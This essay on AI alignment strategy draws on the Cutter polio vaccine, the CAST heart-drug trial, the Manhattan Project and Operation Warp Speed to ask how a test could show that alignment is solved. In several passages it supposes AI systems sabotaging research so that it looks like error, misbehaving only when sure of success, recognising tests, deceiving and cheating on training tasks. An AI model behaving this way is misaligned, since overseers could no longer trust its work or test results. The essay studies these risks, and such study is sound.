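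A large field trial had shown that the vaccine was safe and effective, but it used none of Cutter's vaccine. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), Cutter's lots had passed the required tests, but the charity that sponsored the trial used only the two largest producers to reduce variation. The trial vaccine also had to pass tests in the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories. When the results came out on 12 April 1955, the government licensed six manufacturers and released most lots after only reading the manufacturers' records. Its own laboratory finished the more sensitive tissue-culture test for live virus on about half the lots.

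The records left out lots that manufacturers had discarded, so officials could not see how often the formaldehyde treatment had failed. They had some warning that it could fail, because in March 1954 two of the first six experimental lots failed the government's safety tests and two others failed the manufacturer's.

Dishonesty does not seem to explain the disaster. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reports that the Surgeon General found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately taken short cuts. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book on the episode, Treanor (2006) partly blames a treatment that the manufacturers did not completely understand.

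Doctors and officials found the error quickly. On 25 April, the Public Health Service heard of a child in Chicago paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. By the following evening it knew of five more cases, all in California, and on 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. The pattern of cases pointed clearly to the vaccine. Some occurred in places with no other polio at the time, and in 43 of the 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. That was true of only one in ten cases after Eli Lilly's vaccine.

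The investigators could also compare manufacturers. Within about a month, 69 of the roughly 409,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine had developed polio, a rate of 17 per 100,000. Among nearly five million who received vaccine from four other firms, the rate was below 1 per 100,000. The government suspended the whole vaccination program on 7 May and began releasing vaccine again on 13 May, under stricter testing rules.

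By then the virus had spread to people who had never had the vaccine. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall counted 204 cases linked to Cutter, including 11 deaths, in *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (1955). Only 79 of those people had received the vaccine; 105 were family members of people who had, and 20 were other contacts. Nathanson and Langmuir later attributed more than 250 cases to Cutter in *The Cutter Incident* (1963).

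The vaccine itself worked. In early reports from eleven states and New York City, unvaccinated children had paralytic polio at two to more than five times the rate of vaccinated children. The false success was the belief that a lot was safe because its paperwork was in order. Later testing could not settle every doubt. Suspicious cases also followed one lot from another firm, Wyeth, but several laboratories tested it extensively and never found live virus.

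### Steadier heartbeats and more deaths

Cutter's vaccine harmed people within days and in a recognisable pattern. The harm from the heart drugs encainide and flecainide was neither as quick nor as easy to recognise, and doctors prescribed them widely before anyone discovered that they were killing patients.

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The extra beats were a surrogate, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters.

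Drug companies reportedly helped choose the surrogate measure, a count of extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) relays an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra heartbeats instead. Holman says the cardiologist who led the expert panel had the companies' support and prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its own members acknowledged that suppressing the extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes this account is correct and does not check it. If it is correct, the companies whose drugs had to pass the test raised the false-pass rate by influencing the choice of test.

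The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally counted deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators first gave 2,309 heart attack survivors one of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already passed the surrogate test. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. These two drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

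*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) notes that the companies' earlier records covered more than 3,000 patients without showing this danger. Some heart patients die whatever their doctors do, so a single death couldn't show that the drugs were harmful. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months if they took the drugs and perhaps one if they didn't. The difference became clear only when investigators compared hundreds of similar patients who had been randomly assigned to take the drugs or not.

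CAST is an extreme case, but surrogates also mislead doctors in milder ways. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40 percent. It also describes the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, researchers showed that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that it put more patients in hospital with heart failure.

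### Whether anyone would find the error in alignment

Some alignment errors would come to light much as Cutter's did. If a new model soon began attacking strangers' software, victims would complain and the developer could search its logs. UK AISI found the July 2026 attacks in similar logs. The developer could withdraw the model within hours if it ran only on the developer's own servers, but could not recall it after publishing its weights for anyone to download.

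An error like the one CAST exposed would be much harder to find in AI training. A developer could imitate the trial by randomly assigning tasks to two versions of a model, one trained with the new method and one without, and comparing the number of incidents. This would work for common, recognisable faults. But an AI system's sabotage of a research project could look like an ordinary mistake, which makes it harder to identify than a death. And if a misaligned system misbehaved only when it was confident of success, even a very large trial would show no difference.

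The kind of comparison that exposed Cutter would also be weaker for AI. Officials could compare five manufacturers' products that were in use at once, and most of the supply was good. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, and if the leading developers all adopted the same unsound method, there would be no unaffected group to compare with. This is a reason to keep several methods in use, even after one has passed.

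Monitoring systems after release is still necessary because tests miss some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI models that made more errors than others with similar benchmark scores, which implies that some harms appear only in use. People can usually find and correct such harms in today's models, but that may not last. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. With a far more capable system, the first clear sign of a false success could be irreversible damage.

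A method that really reduces failures can still do harm under some conditions. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI with a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she falls. If a failure is certain to come eventually, and does more damage the more powerful the system is, then a safety measure that only postpones the first failure does net harm. These are strong assumptions, because developers can use a delay to find a better method and can learn from small failures without waiting for a large one.

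### If companies would deploy anyway

The best reply to this is that companies may not be waiting for a solution. If a company would deploy its next system whether or not any alignment method had passed a test, a false pass causes little extra harm, and a sound method prevents harm.

To include this in the model, let *q* be the chance that the company would deploy without a pass, and suppose that deploying with no method is as harmful as deploying with an unsound one. Let *B* be the benefit of a sound solution and *H* the harm of trusting an unsound one. A sound pass is then worth *B* + *qH*, because it may also prevent a harmful deployment, and a false pass adds only (1 − *q*)*H* of expected harm. At a false-pass rate of 20 percent, acting on a pass is worthwhile if *B* is more than 4.2 times *H* when the company would certainly have waited, or more than 1.6 times *H* when there was an even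 chance that it would deploy anyway. If that chance was above 81 percent, acting on the pass is worthwhile even when a sound solution brings no benefit except avoiding the harm.

This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the pass affects only the decision to deploy. A reassured company might also stop monitoring the system, give it access to more sensitive work, or let it run without human review. If the company would certainly have deployed anyway, but its false confidence doubles the harm, then *B* must again be more than 3.2 times *H*, and most of the original objection still applies.

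Evidence is mixed on the first question, whether companies would go ahead regardless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override an accurate evaluation, in which case a failed test would not have stopped the deployment. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) observes that regulators have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as their main evidence, so a false pass could let through a system that a regulator would have blocked.

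Such questions are hard to answer even afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment research and later helped make ChatGPT. In a discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another replied that people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, so the investment should not count as extra.

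A company can commit to keeping its other safeguards after a system passes a safety test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that test results alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. They don't ensure, for example, that the company will maintain its oversight when weakening it would be profitable. If monitoring and human review stay in place, a false pass does less damage and people are more likely to notice it.

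Imperfect methods can still lower risk, and cancer medicine offers some support for this. The FDA can approve a drug early based on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, and ask for proof of benefit later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 such approvals and about 179,000 older patients who received the drugs early. Over half received them for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 percent for uses that later lost their approval. Even so, Naci and colleagues estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life, two-thirds of them from three approvals.

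A poor test was worth using there because a few drugs worked very well and because an ineffective drug mainly harmed the patients who took it, many of whom had few alternatives. An unsound alignment method could harm people who never used the system, as Cutter's vaccine harmed the families of vaccinated children. Early approval also depends on somebody doing the later check, which often doesn't happen on time. Naci and colleagues note that nearly half of the uses the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. The FDA could still withdraw a cancer drug years later, but a developer that relies on an imperfect alignment method needs to know that it could still withdraw the system when the evidence arrives.

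## The Manhattan Project: an uncertain route to a testable goal

People who want a crash program for alignment often cite the Manhattan Project as their model. In 1942 its leaders did not know which method would produce an atomic bomb, how much material a bomb needed, or whether they could finish before the war ended. But they knew what a bomb had to do, and they could test whether it worked.

### Factories before the science

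When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers have to separate it by exploiting a mass difference of about 1 percent, a process called enrichment. Plutonium can also sustain the reaction and is easier to separate, but someone has to make it in a nuclear reactor first, and in early 1942 nobody had built one that worked.

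In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering three ways of enriching uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation) and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) puts the expected cost of each of these five routes at about $100 million. According to the Department of Energy's official history (2010), the committee would not abandon any method because none was clearly ahead. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that James Conant, one of the program's leaders, warned that if they dropped some of the methods, they might be "betting on the slower horse" without knowing it.

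General Leslie Groves took command in September. On 5 October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was good to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

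In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge method because vibration kept breaking parts of a trial machine. They sent the remaining methods straight to full-scale production without pilot plants. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work. DuPont saw little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945, but on 1 December Groves told it to begin design and construction. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. President Roosevelt approved the program on 28 December. The Department of Energy blames the lack of pilot plants for the repeated shutdowns and long troubleshooting that followed.

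Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million and the plutonium works at Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, converts the total to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars and calculates that some 80 percent went to plants that produced bomb material. He suggests the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research.

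### A bomb without fuel and fuel without a bomb

Los Alamos opened in 1943 and worked on two main bomb designs. The gun design used ordinary explosives to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, forming a mass large enough for a chain reaction. The implosion design used explosives around a plutonium core to crush it. The gun design had priority because it was closer to existing weapons and seemed likely to work with either material. A small group studied implosion as a backup.

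In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the earlier sample, which had come from a cyclotron. The extra neutrons would start the chain reaction before a gun could bring two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July further measurements had confirmed that the plutonium gun would never work. The project now had no working design for a plutonium bomb, and neither method of enriching uranium was performing well enough to fuel a uranium bomb.

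J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He did not entirely trust the new measurements, so he made sure that, for the next month, the laboratory could return to the plutonium gun without losing more than a month's work.

Oppenheimer had also suggested a solution to the uranium problem. In June 1944 he proposed using thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over and the Navy was developing separately, to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant, which cost under $16 million. By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn.

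Lenfle points out that Groves and Oppenheimer combined competing approaches, moved people between them, and added a method they had not chosen at the start. Earlier writers had described parallel approaches only as a race in which the manager waits and then picks the winner. Combining and changing approaches required good measurements as much as picking a winner did. Oppenheimer could give up the plutonium gun long before anyone tried to explode one because physicists had counted neutrons. Engineers could link the three enrichment processes because all three produced the same material, and they could measure how enriched it was at every step. Alignment researchers have no common unit for measuring what one method adds to another.

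The measurements could still be misleading. A broken centrifuge was good evidence against that machine but weaker evidence against centrifuges in general. Scherer notes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income countries seeking enriched uranium.

### One bomb tested, one not

Implosion depended on how materials flow under extreme pressure, a field the Los Alamos physicists knew less well. The core had to collapse with perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved before. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945, but so much doubt remained that Groves reluctantly agreed to use one device for a test. The device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki on 9 August.

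The uranium gun bomb had destroyed Hiroshima three days earlier without any full-scale test. Its designers had reason to be confident because they could draw on long experience with guns, and because uranium-235 splits on its own too rarely to cause the problem that had ruined the plutonium gun. By July 1944, in Lenfle's account, the remaining work on the uranium gun was mere engineering. The laboratory could fire the gun without enriched uranium, whereas a nuclear test would have used up most of the project's supply. Groves was also in a hurry. Wellerstein relates that after Trinity, Oppenheimer suggested turning the bomb's uranium into several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

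Even the Manhattan Project relied on partial tests for one of its two bomb designs. This was reasonable because physicists had a theory that let them calculate how the whole bomb would behave from measurements of its parts. A developer would need a similarly good theory to justify deploying a new AI system based on tests of smaller or earlier ones.

Bomb designers could also be wrong about how good their theory was. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No.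 5, whose radio operator died that September.

The full-scale test exposed the error immediately and beyond dispute, which is the best a funder can ask of a success criterion, but it did so by causing the harm. Anyone who plans to find out whether a very capable AI system is safe by running it at full scale faces the same problem, and would have no test site comparable to a remote atoll.

### What a second prototype is worth

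Groves paid for rival methods out of instinct and necessity. Economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, later worked out when this makes sense. One of them, Richard Nelson, went on to write *The Moon and the Ghetto*. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) favoured parallel projects when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

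Scherer reproduces a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 version of the analysis, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. Each has a 40 percent chance of proving in flight to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then finishes a good one, or a poor one if none is good.

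With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that both are poor falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype therefore saves $2 million, and the fighter arrives about seven months sooner. In the table, the fourth column adds Nelson's assumed cost of $1 million for each month of waiting. The last column, which is not part of his example, gives the same total if the test flights cannot distinguish good designs from poor ones and the Air Force must choose at random.

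| Prototypes | Expected cost ($m) | Expected months | Total with cost of waiting ($m) | Total if tests are uninformative ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 | 148 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 158 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 168 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 | 178 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 | 188 |

Building three prototypes is best when the tests can distinguish good designs from poor ones. If they can't, each prototype after the first wastes $10 million and saves no time. A second prototype is worth buying only if the tests are right more than about 76 percent of the time, assuming they are equally accurate for good and poor designs.

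Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes almost 66 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, and it is worth more when the finished product is more valuable. Building prototypes in sequence also depends on tests, because the Air Force must know whether the latest one is good enough to stop.

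Drawing on about fifty case studies of mostly military projects, Klein (1962) argued in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that a developer should commit to the most promising design if it can learn nothing useful about a $100 million system until it has spent all the money. If spending $15 or $20 million would reveal a good deal, the developer should start several designs and eliminate some as it learns more. Klein thought that most projects were closer to the second case. For example, a trial model of a jet engine cost $5 to $15 million and gave a much better forecast of performance than a design study, while a full program could cost more than $150 million.

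Competing teams can be useful even when nobody can rank them, because they may learn from each other and several imperfect methods might work well together, as the three enrichment processes did. Scherer agrees that learning between projects and the value of additional successes strengthen the case for parallel work. This is a fair argument for funding several alignment agendas, but it supports a modest, lasting variety of research better than it supports a crash program. Moving money and people from a failing approach to a succeeding one saved the plutonium bomb in 1944, and a funder who cannot tell which alignment agendas are failing has no way to do the same.

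Mistakes may also be harder to recover from in alignment than in Nelson's example. An Air Force that picks a poor design pays more and waits longer but still gets a fighter that flies, whereas a developer might not learn that its alignment method is unsound until after deployment.

### Three plans for an AI project

Calls for a new Manhattan Project are so common that Wellerstein, in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), found someone making one almost every week, for causes from cancer to solar power. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist, admitted that the phrase was a cliché and argued that AI was the rare exception. His plan, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), would have bought five things:

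- a joint body in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed their plans in confidence and agreed on safety protocols
- government data centres cut off from outside networks
- compulsory cooperation between the companies on alignment research, with risky models trained and tested only in the secure centres
- facilities where outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models
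- a computing service on which the government could train models for its own use

Low-risk work would have continued as before. Companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have had to accept audits, and the largest training runs could have taken place only in the government's centres. Hammond compared the Manhattan Project's cost, which he put at $24 billion, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. The larger sum would have paid for 120 such runs. He wanted the government to build models well beyond what companies could then afford, including ones that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see their abilities years early and perhaps observe a hostile system's behaviour directly.

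Officials could have checked almost everything on Hammond's list, such as whether a data centre was connected to a network or whether researchers had access to a model. The plan was also well suited to finding failures, but it had no test for whether someone had solved alignment. Hammond accepted that his project could produce a runaway superintelligence, and preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. Like the Castle Bravo test, the project could have revealed a danger by causing it, though Hammond had more confidence in the containment.

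Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, had earlier imagined a project that starts much later. Leading AI scientists realise that someone will, within months or years, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and that it will probably be catastrophic without a deliberate effort to prevent this. A government or company then gives dozens of them tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Van Merwijk used this scenario to ask what such a team would need on its first day, without arguing that it was likely or desirable. His answer was a shared understanding of the problem and a rough roadmap to a solution. He thought neither existed, and doubted that even 40 excellent, well-funded scientists could supply the roadmap in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

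The history supports van Merwijk. By 1940 physicists had published the main facts about nuclear fission, and Groves's scientists disagreed about quantities and methods but not about what a chain reaction was. In van Merwijk's view, the useful work before a crash program is research that clarifies the danger and narrows the possible approaches. But he didn't say how to tell when the roadmap would be good enough to start spending.

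In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) addresses that uncertainty more directly. She takes no position on whether the US government should bring AGI development under its control, but asks how it could limit the dangers if it did. The project she describes would keep reassessing how hard alignment is. It would treat persistent deception, cheating on training tasks and vulnerability to jailbreaks as signs that alignment is hard, and remedies that kept working as models grew as signs that it is easier. Each research agenda would have its own team, and teams could merge behind one that looked especially promising. Before each new stage of development, the project would need a positive argument that going ahead was safe, and a board with legal authority could refuse. The leadership would also keep the option of giving up the race to AGI.

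This is closer to how Groves and Oppenheimer worked than Hammond's plan is, because it leaves the difficulty of the problem to be discovered along the way. If deception persists after every remedy, the project has good grounds to stop, but its disappearance would be weaker evidence of success, because the models may only have learned to recognise the tests. The teams might then merge behind a method that hides the problem. The requirement for a positive safety argument offers some protection, provided that the board demands more than a fall in measured deception.

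### Friederich and Dung's objection

Friederich and Dung think the comparison itself misleads people. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026, *Mind & Language*), they argue that talk of "solving the alignment problem" often treats alignment as binary, a natural kind, mainly a technical and scientific problem, realistically achievable, or clearly operationalizable. They say that each of these assumptions may be false, and that the framing may push public debate and decisions towards building and deploying AI faster than is responsible.

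The doubt about whether alignment is binary is well founded, but it is the weakest objection to a crash program. Models clearly misbehave to different degrees, as they did in UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises. Bombs also vary in yield. A funder can turn any quantity into a pass or a fail by choosing a threshold, though it is hard to choose a meaningful one.

Uranium-235 is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world regardless of how people sort things. Alignment looks much less like one. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align and what qualities it should have. On one common definition, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, so a developer can improve alignment simply by making the system better at its job. Researchers who worry about a capable system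 with hidden aims would not accept that as progress. If researchers are using one word for several problems, a project with a single goal would have to choose one problem and leave the others unsolved.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further than Friederich and Dung on two of their points. He argues that no concrete version of alignment can be solved, and that a solution might not prevent much harm anyway, because serious risks will come from many people and AI systems interacting. The second argument is a good reason not to expect one project to make AI safe, but a weaker reason not to fund the technical part, since Los Alamos could build a bomb without deciding how governments should control it. The first argument would rule out a crash program if it were right, but doubt about success would not. DuPont rated its own chances as low in 1942, and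 Groves went ahead because he could find out whether the project would work.

The most important assumption is that alignment is clearly operationalizable, meaning that researchers can define a procedure for measuring it. On this point the evidence favours Friederich and Dung, because neither benchmarks nor behavioural tests yet measure alignment reliably. Measurements may improve, and researchers can already define and test for particular faults. That would justify urgent spending on those faults, a much narrower goal than solving alignment.

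Their claim about haste is harder to assess. Hammond's argument fits it, since he used the comparison to oppose a pause and support building more powerful models. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a US congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. That proposal fits the claim too, although it was a plan for capability, not alignment. But van Merwijk used the comparison to argue for groundwork, and Hastings-Woodhouse planned for a central project that could stop. The framing is compatible with caution, but it could still make caution less likely. That depends on how officials and the public respond to it, which a few proposals can't show.

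### How the bomb scores on the four properties

The Manhattan Project's success criterion was unusually strong on all four properties. In 1943, more than two years before the Trinity test, Los Alamos could state its goal as a practical weapon that released energy through a fast chain reaction. Checking was cheap compared with the rest of the work, since the laboratory that designed and tested the bombs took only about 4 percent of the budget. Nobody could have produced an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT without solving the problem, and everyone who saw it accepted the result.

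People still disagree about the project's wider purpose. In the discussion under van Merwijk's post, one commenter counts it as a failure because the war in Europe ended before the bomb was ready. Van Merwijk replies that the better test is whether the United States had the bomb before an Axis power did. Groves did not need to settle this disagreement to know whether his bomb worked. The leaders of an alignment project would have to decide which problem they were trying to solve before they could choose a test.

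## Operation Warp Speed: many vaccines and one trial endpoint

The problem Operation Warp Speed had to solve was already defined when the program began. A COVID-19 vaccine would work if fewer vaccinated than unvaccinated people fell ill, and doctors already knew how to count cases. The US Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services announced the program on 15 May 2020. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, gives the goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The FDA authorised two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genome.

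### Six vaccines on three technologies

Officials feared that a whole vaccine technology might fail, so they backed six vaccines based on three different ones. Moderna and Pfizer (with its German partner BioNTech) used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make a viral protein. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside a virus altered so it could not reproduce. Novavax and Sanofi (with GSK) injected the protein itself, an older, proven method. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used either of the first two technologies.

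Officials expected to receive 400 million doses of Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines by the end of May 2021, enough for 200 million people, and 87 million doses of Janssen's single-dose vaccine. If they had left out mRNA because it was unproven, they would have had only Janssen's 87 million doses for about 265 million adults.

But all six vaccines targeted the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If immunity to that protein had not protected people, all six would have failed. Funding several vaccines guarded against failures in delivery and manufacturing, but the program relied on earlier research for the choice of target.

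### Contracts that divided the risk

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The table shows each company's first contract for 100 million doses.

| Company | Technology | Government paid for development | First dose contract | When the company was paid | US emergency authorisation |
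|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | No | $1.95 billion | After authorisation, on delivery | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Yes | $1.2 billion | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Altered virus | Yes | $1.0 billion | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | Yes | $1.6 billion | At milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Altered virus | Yes | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Never |
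| Sanofi | Protein | Yes | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Never |

Pfizer's contract was pull funding. The government promised to pay $19.50 a dose, but only for doses that Pfizer delivered after the FDA authorised the vaccine. If Pfizer had abandoned the vaccine because it was unsafe or ineffective, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost.

The other five companies received push funding as well. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, got $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August it got a contract for doses at $12.25 each, with payments as it reached agreed milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised the vaccine. The contract added $3 a dose if the vaccine was authorised by 31 January 2021, which it was. The lower price doesn't show that the government got a better bargain, because it had paid for development separately and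 would have lost much of its money if the vaccine had failed.

Push funding also gave officials more information. The five companies let them into their factories to watch production and spot problems, while Pfizer did not. As officials learned how each vaccine was doing, they could rely more on some companies and less on others. A funder who pays only for a finished product loses much of this information. That matters little if the final test is reliable, but a funder of alignment research would have more need to see how researchers got their results.

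### Doing the steps at the same time

Vaccine developers usually test a vaccine in animals, then in fewer than 100 people for safety (phase 1), then in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally in thousands (phase 3). Each phase costs more than the last, so they wait for the results of one before deciding whether to pay for the next.

GAO found that every Warp Speed company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One company spent three weeks, rather than the usual six months or so, reviewing its data before moving towards phase 3. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They used data from other vaccines based on the same technology or ran the animal studies alongside the trials.

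The vaccine companies also started making vaccine on a large scale while the trials were still running. Five of the six had begun commercial-scale production by January 2021. The government helped them find factory space, gave their supply orders priority over other customers' and sped up visas for foreign engineers. If a vaccine failed its trial, its maker would have to throw away the doses, but nobody would have received them.

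The FDA also worked in parallel, advising companies on trial design as they went along. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), a later version of guidance from October 2020, it asked companies to send manufacturing data at least a month before applying and to notify it within 24 hours of a trial analysis that might support an application.

Most of the added risk was financial, but some fell on volunteers, who joined large trials when less was known about the vaccines than usual. Every company did first collect safety and immune data from a small group. One company told auditors that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose one that had a good chance of working but might be higher than necessary. Even with these shortcuts, the companies still had to test whether their vaccines prevented disease.

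### The test every vaccine had to pass

FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), published in June before Pfizer and Moderna began their phase 3 trials, called for trials that randomly assigned volunteers to vaccine or placebo and compared confirmed cases of infection or disease. The measured efficacy, the percentage by which the vaccine reduced the rate of illness, had to be at least 50 percent. The lower end of its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, had to be above 30 percent. The same standard applied if a company analyzed the results early.

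Heidt reports in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that some experts thought the 50 percent threshold was too low and others thought it was too demanding. But the trial results were so strong that the choice hardly mattered.

| Trial | Volunteers | Cases in vaccine group | Cases in placebo group | Efficacy (95% interval) | Severe cases, vaccine and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
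| Pfizer | 43,448 | 8 | 162 | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 1 and 9 |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 11 | 185 | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) | 0 and 30 |

These rules let officials fund many candidates with little risk that a weak one would pass by luck. Suppose 170 people fall ill in a trial with two groups of equal size. The vaccine passes only if no more than about 55 of them were in the vaccinated group. A useless vaccine would do that well only a few times in a million. A vaccine that was really 30 percent effective would pass at most 2.5 percent of the time, and if all six candidates had been that weak, the chance that at least one would pass was no more than about 14 percent.

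The FDA also refused to accept a surrogate endpoint, such as antibody levels. Companies could have measured these within weeks, but nobody yet knew what level would protect people. Some experimental vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had also led to lung damage in animals later exposed to the virus. A COVID-19 vaccine might therefore produce an immune response and still make the disease worse, much as encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats and killed patients. Pfizer's trial had a rule to stop if too many of the severe cases were among vaccinated people.

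### Who could see the results, and who could refuse

Pfizer designed and ran its own trial, and collected and analysed the data. Because it had billions of dollars at stake, the value of the result depended on limits to what the company could see and do.

Both trials were observer-blind, meaning neither the volunteers nor the staff assessing them knew who had received the vaccine. A data and safety monitoring board, a committee of outside experts, could see results by group during the trial. SciTechDaily reports that a board appointed by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government research agency, monitored Moderna's cases throughout. Moderna announced an early result after 95 cases and a fuller one after 196 (Healio, 2020).

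*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* emphasises that such a board only advises the company. Its objections can still embarrass the company, however. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79 percent effective in its American trial. The trial's board complained that the company might have used outdated data, NIAID made the complaint public, and within days AstraZeneca lowered the figure to 76 percent.

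The FDA had the power to refuse authorisation. It required at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results, and said it would reject applications if it could not verify the quality of the product, the conduct of the trials or the integrity of the data. In October 2020, despite White House objections, it published a requirement for a median of two months' follow-up, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible.

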